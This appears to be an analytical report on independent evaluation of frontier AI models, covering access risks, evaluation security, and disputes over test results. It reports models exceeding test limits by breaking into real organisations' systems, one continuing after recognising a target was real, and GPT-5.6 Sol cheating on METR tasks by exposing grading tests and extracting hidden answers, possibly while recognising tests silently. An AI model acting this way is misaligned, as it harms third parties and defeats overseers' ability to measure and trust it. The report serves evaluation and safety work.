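Companies have considered barring evaluators from working for two developers at once. This would better protect their secrets, but it would also tie up scarce experts and make companies harder to compare. The information needed to judge a model's risk can also overlap with what companies consider crucial intellectual property, a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*).

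### Which access creates which risk

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) matches types of access to security risks. The researchers, who work with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Their Access–Risk Matrix rates a risk "high" if an attack would be much harder without a given type of access, and "medium" if the access helps an attacker but is not the main means of attack.

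| What the evaluator can use | High risk | Medium risk |
|---|---|---|
| The model's outputs, including token probabilities | Bypassing safeguards | Theft, harmful use, stolen credentials, access that outlasts the test |
| Internals, read only | Theft, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, bypassing safeguards, harmful use, stolen credentials |
| Internals, with permission to change them | Manipulation of the model, bypassing safeguards, harmful use, access that outlasts the test | Theft, accidental exposure, stolen credentials |
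| System prompts and settings | None | Bypassing safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, access that outlasts the test |
| Training data | Reconstruction, accidental exposure | Manipulation of the model, harmful use, stolen credentials |
| Test data and results | Accidental exposure | Reconstruction, bypassing safeguards, stolen credentials |
| Tools and network connections | Access that outlasts the test | Bypassing safeguards |
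| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials, access that outlasts the test | Theft, manipulation of the model, harmful use, accidental exposure |

"Reconstruction" means learning enough about how a developer built a model to make a similar one. A developer can use the matrix to choose precautions for the access it grants. For example, someone who only reads activations cannot plant a backdoor, so the developer should concentrate on preventing theft and accidental exposure. The matrix also shows that black-box access has risks.

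The ratings are expert judgements about how much a type of access helps an attacker. They don't measure how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do, so a developer cannot add them up to justify refusing access. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google, itself a developer, supported the project.

The matrix, which RUSI published in May 2026, covers harm that people cause, deliberately or by accident, but not misbehaviour by the model itself. By August, several companies and a government institute had reported that models had attacked real systems during tests.

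### Models that left the test

In July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had searched 141,006 test runs and found the break-ins in six of them. Irregular had built the test environments. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

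The models were looking for a hidden piece of text in a fictional network and treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. One model kept attacking after recognising that a target was real. Another correctly concluded that it was on the open internet, then convinced itself otherwise and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. A third broke into its target and stopped when it realised that the target was real.

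These incidents strongly support the developers' case because they resulted from conditions that good tests require. Anthropic had switched off the classifiers to measure what the models could do, and it says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks. The models had been trained to refuse harmful requests, unlike helpful-only versions, but that training was not enough to prevent the break-ins.

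Such events are rare, but evaluators run many tests. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, and at that rate an evaluation with 5,000 independent runs would have about a 19% chance of at least one break-in. But the risk depends heavily on the scenario. Four of the six runs used the same one, in which the fictional company shared its name with a real website.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains why the attacks were hard to notice. They occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs of a hacking test are normally full of suspicious activity. Irregular typically had 48 to 72 hours to run an evaluation of thousands of simulations or more. Developers who set such deadlines leave evaluators little time to check that the test environment is sealed, so brief access can be less secure as well as less informative.

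Other testers had similar trouble. Britain's AISI reported an incident in August in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after AISI had deliberately given it access. OpenAI disclosed that its models had exceeded the intended limits of outside cyber tests, including some run by AISI. Outside testers were not responsible for every incident, since OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face from one of OpenAI's own tests. A developer that tests an unprotected model in-house still has to contain it.

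### Access that can be withdrawn

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that external cyber evaluations had resumed under new conditions, so they were halted for at most 39 days. Anthropic describes its pause in internal tests as brief.

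The halt was sensible, because Anthropic did not yet know how many other test environments were connected to the internet. But it also applied to outside evaluators who had done nothing wrong. They could not test the cyber abilities of Anthropic's unreleased models until Anthropic restored their access. If Anthropic had needed to decide whether to release a model during that time, it might have had to rely on its own results alone.

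Developers can withdraw voluntary access at any time, and when they cite security as the reason, outsiders can rarely check it. Nothing suggests that Anthropic used the incidents to avoid an unwelcome finding, but another developer could use similar incidents that way. An agreement could reduce this risk by requiring the developer to state why it has suspended access and what has to change before access is restored. It could also require the developer to make up the lost days. Otherwise, an evaluator that loses five days of an eight-day test may have a result too weak to publish.

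Anthropic now asks everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow these practices:

- Run tests in an isolated environment without internet access by default, and verify the isolation before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape under close human supervision before the real test begins.
- Check that each task is solvable, because models often look for another way round an impossible one.
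- State which systems the model may attack, and phrase limits as instructions instead of claims about the environment.
- Monitor every run continuously, and end it if the model goes beyond its permitted scope.

Most of these practices would make evaluations safer and their results more reliable. For instance, an impossible task can't measure a model's skill. But real attackers use the internet, and Irregular argues that some scenarios need internet access to be realistic. Anthropic allows exceptions when it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds.

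The monitor can also lower the score. Suppose a model would complete an attack in 40% of runs, but the monitor mistakenly stops one in ten of those runs. The measured success rate is then 36%. Irregular says existing monitors often flag permitted attacks, so such mistakes are likely. Evaluators should report stopped runs separately instead of counting them as failures.

### Two break-ins at METR

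Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and used it for three weeks, consuming credits worth about $600,000. The key gave access only to public models. A developer had donated the credits, so no rising bill alerted METR to the theft, and METR could not set a spending limit on the key at the time.

In May, attackers who may have wanted access to advanced models searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. During the same period, a fault in one of METR's services made some sensitive outputs from restricted models accessible in principle. An independent security researcher found and reported the fault. METR believes that the attackers did not find it and that nobody took sensitive information in either incident.

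METR's separation of sensitive and ordinary work limited the damage in March, because the researcher whose key was stolen had no access to unreleased models. In May, the separation failed when sensitive outputs ended up in a database meant for ordinary ones. METR has since hired a security lead, isolated its public services and added alerts for unusual spending. Developers have good reason to require such measures before granting access. Developers could also help pay for them, since a small evaluator may otherwise have to choose between hiring a security engineer and hiring a researcher.

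### Research interfaces

Developers can let outsiders study a model without giving them a copy. The arrangements below protect secrets, but they would not have prevented the July break-ins, because an agent with a network connection can attack real systems wherever its weights are stored.

With a research interface, the evaluator submits a program that specifies the prompts, the layers to examine and any changes to the activations. The program runs on the developer's servers, where the weights are stored, and returns the requested activations or a result calculated from them.

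Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues (2025) built a public service of this kind, which they describe in *NNsight and NDIF*. It lets researchers examine open models as large as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The main difficulty is the amount of data. In that model, the activations for one token at one layer are 16,384 numbers, or about 33 kilobytes. A transcript of 10,000 tokens would produce about 41 gigabytes across all 126 layers.

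Because the weights of Llama are already public, this demonstration does not prove that such an interface can keep weights secret. Activations can even reveal them. Suppose the interface returns both the values that enter a table of weights and the values that leave it. If the columns of X are the inputs and the columns of Y are the outputs, then

Y = W X, so W = Y X⁻¹.

An evaluator who can see the activations entering and leaving a weight matrix can calculate the matrix itself. This requires only as many linearly independent inputs as the matrix has columns, which could mean a few tens of thousands of tokens. The developer can prevent this by limiting which activations it returns, or by running the evaluator's probe itself and returning only the score. The score may be all the evaluator needs to test whether a model recognises that it is being evaluated.

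### Working on the developer's premises

On-site testing allows deeper access because nothing has to leave the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, and the two could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers, who worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary.

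This works for a model of any size and needs almost no extra computing, but it takes people's time, which is harder to increase. According to Mother Jones, the outside researchers in the separate investigation of the Hugging Face break-in had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.

ITPro reports that OpenAI's newer embedded assessors may receive checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what their work requires. On-site testing lets developers give this access with less risk of theft, but evaluators still leave with what they have learned. On-site testing also does little to keep the evaluators' test questions private.

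### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted even from the computer's owner. It can protect both sides in an evaluation, which would work as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that runs the test and calculates the score.
2. The enclave loads the program and produces a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies exactly what it has loaded.
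3. Both sides check the attestation. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the test inside the enclave and returns only the agreed results.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) describes a prototype that lets an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights and keeps the test questions hidden from the developer. The prototype ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1 models. Such protection can require little extra computing. Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that the confidential mode of Nvidia's H100 chip slowed typical requests by less than 7% in tests with models of up to 70 billion parameters.

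These results do not yet show that enclaves can handle the largest closed models, which run on many chips at once, or long cyber tests, in which the model needs tools and a network. Charnock and colleagues point out that enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time. Enclaves are also vulnerable to physical attacks. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, which used cheap equipment connected to a server's memory to extract the keys that sign attestations. A developer that owns the hardware might use such an attack to forge an attestation, so the evaluator may prefer hardware that a third party controls.

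### Proving a score

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret data it used. To prove a model's evaluation score, the developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, which reveals nothing about them but prevents the developer from changing them unnoticed. The evaluator then submits the questions and the grading rules. The developer runs the model on its own servers and returns the score, along with a proof that the model with that fingerprint produced it. The evaluator can check the proof without having the weights or trusting the developer's hardware.

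Proving a model's output takes a lot of computation. *zkPyTorch* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reported that its system took about 150 seconds per token to prove the output of Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take about 21 hours to prove, and one attempt at a cyber task with 50 million tokens, the limit AISI has used, would take almost 240 years. Developers could divide the work among many machines, but the largest models have far more parameters.

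Even if a proof took little compute, it would not show that customers use the fingerprinted model unless the developer also proved that their answers came from it. The developer would also see the test questions, which an enclave would hide. It could run a test 20 times and reveal only the proof of the lowest score. To prevent this, both sides would have to agree in advance on the number of runs and require a proof for each.

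A proof also doesn't show whether the elicitation was adequate. Even if the proof is flawless, a score obtained with a poor harness is only a lower bound on the model's capability.

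## How results are disputed: three cases

In the disputes below, people disagreed about what should count as a success, who had been able to run the test, and which models belonged in the comparison. Nobody accused anyone of reporting a false number, so a valid proof of a score would not have settled any of these disputes.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: does cheating count?

On 26 June 2026, METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, and concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. METR had better access than most outsiders get, including the raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness. Few others could check the result at first because OpenAI had limited the launch to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. OpenAI published the system card for the wider release on 9 July.

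METR's main measurement was the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. If t is the time a task takes a skilled person, the curve that METR fits to the model's results can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

P(t) is the predicted chance of success, b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, P(t) is one half. A horizon of 11 hours therefore describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the model can work. METR notes that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

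Sol often did not solve the tasks as METR intended. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same simple harness. It calculated the horizon in three ways:

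| How METR counted a cheating run | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

A small example shows how the same runs can produce such different numbers. Rearranging the formula gives

h = t × (p / (1 − p))^(1/b),

where p is the success rate on tasks of length t. Suppose that on 16-hour tasks a model succeeds honestly in a third of its runs, cheats in a third and fails in a third. Its success rate is then 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3, depending on the treatment. If b is 1, the horizon is 8, 16 or 32 hours. If the curve is flatter and b is 0.5, it is 4, 16 or 64 hours. METR fits the curve to all its tasks at once, but the problem is the same. Cheating on long tasks, when it counts as success, also makes the curve flatter, and the point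 where it crosses 50% can end up far beyond the longest task in the suite.

Each way of scoring the cheating runs has a flaw. Counting them as failures can underestimate the model, because it might have been able to do the work without the shortcut. Counting them as successes credits the model with a skill it did not demonstrate. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on the other runs, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Leaving them out also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, so METR must have flagged all its runs of those tasks. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust, and its task suite is unreliable above 16 hours anyway.

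The 11.3-hour estimate also depends on METR having caught the cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for suspicious runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that Apollo Research found Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI cautions in its system card that this could mean Sol recognises tests without saying so. If Sol can also cheat without writing about it, even the lowest estimate may be too high.

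Time horizons are imprecise even when a model doesn't cheat. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Sol's estimate of 11.3 hours would then range from about 5 to 26 hours. How cheating is scored has a larger effect, changing the estimate by a factor of more than 20.

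Some coverage still used the numbers to rank Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* put Claude Mythos Preview in the lead with "at least 16 hours", and Transformer placed Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. Both rankings rely on the 11.3-hour estimate, whose interval runs to 40 hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) was more careful about the 270-hour figure at the other extreme, and explained that the evaluation does not establish that Sol can reliably do that much human work.

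### What METR's conclusion about Sol rested on

METR could not rely on its own measurement, so it based its conclusion about automated research on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These led it to believe that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months earlier, it could support its conclusion directly with a measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

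The trend makes the highest number for Sol hard to believe. METR estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about 4.6 doublings, or 20 months. But evaluators test a new model partly to find out whether it has departed from the trend, so the trend alone is not enough to determine whether Sol has.

OpenAI's scores are more direct evidence, but OpenAI was reporting on its own model and had the right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi also concluded that Sol was a substantial improvement on GPT-5.5 but still short of Mythos. This adds little independent support, because he was reading OpenAI's system card.

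OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol stayed below the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR made a weaker claim, ruling out only "Critical", the level above "High", so it did not confirm OpenAI's assessment.

Other critics object to the test itself. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too unlike real software work, because a program can score all of them, none involves other agents, and very few penalize mistakes. He also considers METR's sample of human testers small and biased. METR acknowledges that models do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when grading is holistic instead of automatic. In Sol's case, this criticism supports METR's conclusion. If the suite makes models look more useful than they are in real research, a model that struggles with parts of it is even less likely to automate a laboratory.

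Better evidence came in November from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often the company's agents complete its real research tasks without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to customers. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that charts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate the length of tasks AI can handle in practice.

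Naam's argument is strong when applied to agents working alone. By October, OpenAI had newer models than Sol, and its agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. The data are weaker evidence about how much AI speeds up research, because an agent that needs a short correction would count as a failure but could still save a researcher most of an afternoon. The data are also OpenAI's own estimates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as wanting "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence" on this subject.

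The 270-hour estimate has become even less plausible since METR added longer tasks to its suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If Astra manages roughly 40 hours, its predecessor is unlikely to have managed 270. But *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi) reports that OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement. For a model that close to dangerous capabilities, METR's indirect argument that it is "probably on trend" would be a poor substitute for a measurement.

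METR could settle the number for Sol by closing the loopholes Sol used and rerunning those tasks, while a second team scores the old transcripts without seeing METR's labels. METR could also change the instructions, since it suspects that prompts and task wording affect how much a model cheats. Mantas Mazeika of the non-profit Center for AI Safety says in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that telling a model to do its own work sometimes helps. METR would also have to test the right version of Sol, because OpenAI released a new one in August while the July version stayed in use in Codex.

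The same difficulty will arise with other models. CheatBench, a benchmark from Mazeika's group, measures how often models take illegitimate shortcuts. On its index, Claude Opus 5.5 has a cheating probability of 11%, compared with 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek and 78% for Grok. A comparison between two of these models could depend more on how carefully someone checks the transcripts for cheating than on which model is better at the tasks.

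### Claude Mythos Preview: who could check?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected companies and organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix their systems before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic claimed that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

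More than 99% of these flaws were still unpatched when Anthropic made the claim, so publishing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic fingerprints, called hashes, of some of the reports it was holding back. After the software's maintainers fix a flaw and Anthropic releases its report, anyone can compute the report's hash and compare it with the published one to confirm that Anthropic had the report in April. The hash cannot show that the flaw was serious, or how much help the model had in finding it.

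Anthropic also had contractors check 198 of the model's reports by hand. In 89% of cases, their severity rating matched the model's exactly. Critics objected that 198 reviews were a weak basis for a claim about thousands, but they would have done better to ask how Anthropic chose the reports. If it drew them at random, the 89% would be accurate to within about four percentage points, however many thousands there were. If it picked the most promising ones, even 1,000 reviews would be little evidence about the rest.

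AISI could run Mythos Preview itself, without relying on Anthropic's account, and found that the model completed the 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. But this is only indirect evidence for Anthropic's most striking claim, because attacking a simulated network takes different skills from finding unknown flaws in software that experts have examined for decades.

The most detailed technical objection came from AISLE, a company that uses AI to find vulnerabilities. It took flaws that Anthropic had made public, isolated the relevant code and showed it to other models, including small open-weight ones. Anthropic's announcement had featured a vulnerability in FreeBSD, another operating system, and all eight models AISLE tried spotted it. AISLE argued that the advantage lies mostly in the system around the model, which selects the code to examine and checks the model's findings, and that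 cheaper models can do much of the remaining work.

Recognising a flaw when shown the code that contains it is much easier than finding it in a whole program. Suppose one of a program's 10,000 functions contains a serious flaw. A model that always flags that function but also flags 20% of the sound ones would raise about 2,000 false alarms, yet it would get a perfect score in a test that showed it only the flawed function. AISLE's experiment is therefore good evidence that small models understand such flaws, but not that they could have found them as Mythos Preview did. AISLE replies that a good harness can narrow the search, which is reasonable, but showing this requires running the whole search with a small model.

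Other sceptics pointed to the similar cyber scores of GPT-5.5. These scores weaken the claim that Mythos Preview was uniquely capable, but they make the claim that such capabilities exist more credible, since a second company had built a model that showed them. Some of the argument about "hype" confused these claims, although a model can be dangerous without being far ahead of its rivals.

| Claim about Mythos Preview | What outsiders could check in April 2026 | What they can check now |
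|---|---|---|
| It found thousands of serious flaws | The few that Anthropic had published | Further reports, as maintainers fix the flaws and Anthropic releases the details |
| It can complete long attacks on weak networks | AISI's published result | AISI's later results for a newer checkpoint and for rival models |
| It is better at hacking than other models | Other models' performance on isolated code | AISI's comparisons with GPT-5.5, though from few attempts |
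| Restricting it reduced the danger | Almost nothing | Still very little, without records of what attackers tried |

Ordinary researchers still can't resolve the dispute by testing a newer Mythos model themselves, because the classifiers on the public version, Claude Fable 5, interfere with those tests.

The best test would use versions of real programs from before anyone had fixed the flaws. An independent team would give Mythos Preview and several other models the whole program, the same harness and the same budget, then count the real flaws and false alarms each model reported. The other models' training data would need to end before April, since later data may include descriptions of the bugs. Open-weight models are convenient for this because anyone who kept a copy of the old weights can still run them. The only remaining requirement is Anthropic's permission to include Mythos Preview.

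### Chinese open-weight models: compared with what?

Evaluators don't need a developer's permission to test models whose weights anyone can download. In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. It downloaded the weights, ran the models on its own servers, and compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models did worse on almost all the benchmarks. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

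CAISI later found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but still behind the leading American models. In May 2026, it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, whereas DeepSeek's technical report had put the gap at roughly three to six months. In July, Britain's AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

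These estimates can all be right, because they don't measure the same thing. AISI's estimate covers one field, while CAISI's combines several. CAISI also used some private tests, and a developer's public scores can be too high if the model has seen similar questions in training.

A lag in months is sensitive to small changes in the test. One way to define it is the time since a leading model first performed as well as the open model does now. If the leading models' time horizon doubles every D months, and the horizons today are F for the leader and O for the open model, the lag is

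D × log₂(F / O).

With a doubling every four months, a lag of four to seven months means the leader's horizon is 2 to 3.4 times as long. If a better harness lengthened the open model's horizon by half and left the leader's unchanged, the lag would fall by 4 × log₂(1.5), or about 2.3 months. A few weeks of engineering could therefore account for much of the difference between CAISI's estimate and DeepSeek's. The same effort might improve the leader's score too, so an evaluator has to put equal effort into both models.

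An evaluator also has to choose whether to budget the same number of tokens or the same amount of money for each model. If the open model costs a tenth as much per token, equal spending buys it ten times as many tokens, or about 3.3 doublings. If each doubling added four percentage points to its success rate, its score would be about 13 points higher than with equal tokens. Equal tokens make sense for comparing how well two models use a given amount of computing, but equal spending is better for estimating what a criminal with $10,000 could do.

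CAISI's 2025 evaluation compared costs and found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. Such a figure can change quickly. Many companies sell access to the same open weights at different prices, and someone with spare hardware may pay only for electricity.

Even the choice of comparison model is debatable. An official who wants to know when criminals will have a given skill should compare an open model with the best closed model that criminals can use. For someone interested in the race between countries, the right comparison may be a restricted model such as Mythos 5, or one that a company still uses only internally. If the leading developer had its model for two months before release, measuring the lag from internal use rather than release makes it two months longer, even though the test results are the same.

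CAISI's security findings drew the sharpest objections. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, complained that the evaluation portrayed an open release as a security threat despite finding no backdoor or hidden data transfer. He also argued that it blurred the difference between DeepSeek's online service and weights people run on their own computers. This difference matters for privacy because a model on a private machine need not send anything to China.

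The 94% compliance rate shows that R1-0528 was easier to misuse as released, but it matters less for judging dangerous capabilities than it appears to. Anyone with a model's weights can train away its refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in its own tests, so an 8% compliance rate would offer little lasting protection even in an open American model. Evaluators could compare the danger better by retraining both models to comply and then measuring what they can do.

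Critics have another reason for suspicion because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary presented the 2025 results as evidence of American superiority. That isn't a reason to dismiss the scores, since a Chinese university or a private company could download the same weights and try to show that CAISI was wrong. The developers' permission matters little here. METR's list of evaluations includes tests of DeepSeek-R1 and a later group of DeepSeek and Qwen models, all done without the companies' involvement.

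Repeating a test still takes care. Before METR evaluates an open model, it has to find a provider that runs the model correctly and reliably and does not keep the data, since METR's tasks are private. A provider that compresses the weights or makes a mistake in the prompt format may lower the score of what is nominally the same model. Outsiders also can't repeat CAISI's private tests. In ten years, they could still run DeepSeek V3.1 exactly as CAISI did, but the closed models it was compared with, such as GPT-5, may no longer be available.

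The remaining disagreement could shrink considerably if CAISI and AISI published their harnesses, token limits and the exact versions they compared, and reported the lag at equal token use and at equal spending. DeepSeek or anyone else could then submit a better harness, and the institutes could run it on their private tasks. If the lag stayed near eight months, poor elicitation would be a much less convincing explanation for it.

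### Scoring, access and comparison

More access to the model would have done little to settle the dispute over Sol. METR had Sol's raw reasoning and several versions of the model, but its estimates still differed more than twentyfold because its tasks had loopholes, and no scoring rule could recover what Sol would have done without them. Settling that dispute requires better tasks. With Mythos Preview, lack of access was most of the problem. AISLE had to argue from isolated code, and the sceptics who cited GPT-5.5 had to argue from another company's model. With a few weeks' access to Mythos Preview, they could have answered many of their questions.

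The Chinese models' weights are public, so the dispute is over how to test the models and what to compare them with. This is the healthiest of these disputes because a critic who objects to CAISI's harness or budget can run the model with a different one and publish the result. But no experiment can decide whether an open model should be compared with what criminals can use or with models that a rival company keeps private. The evaluator has to choose the comparison based on the decision the results will inform, and should announce that choice before seeing the scores.
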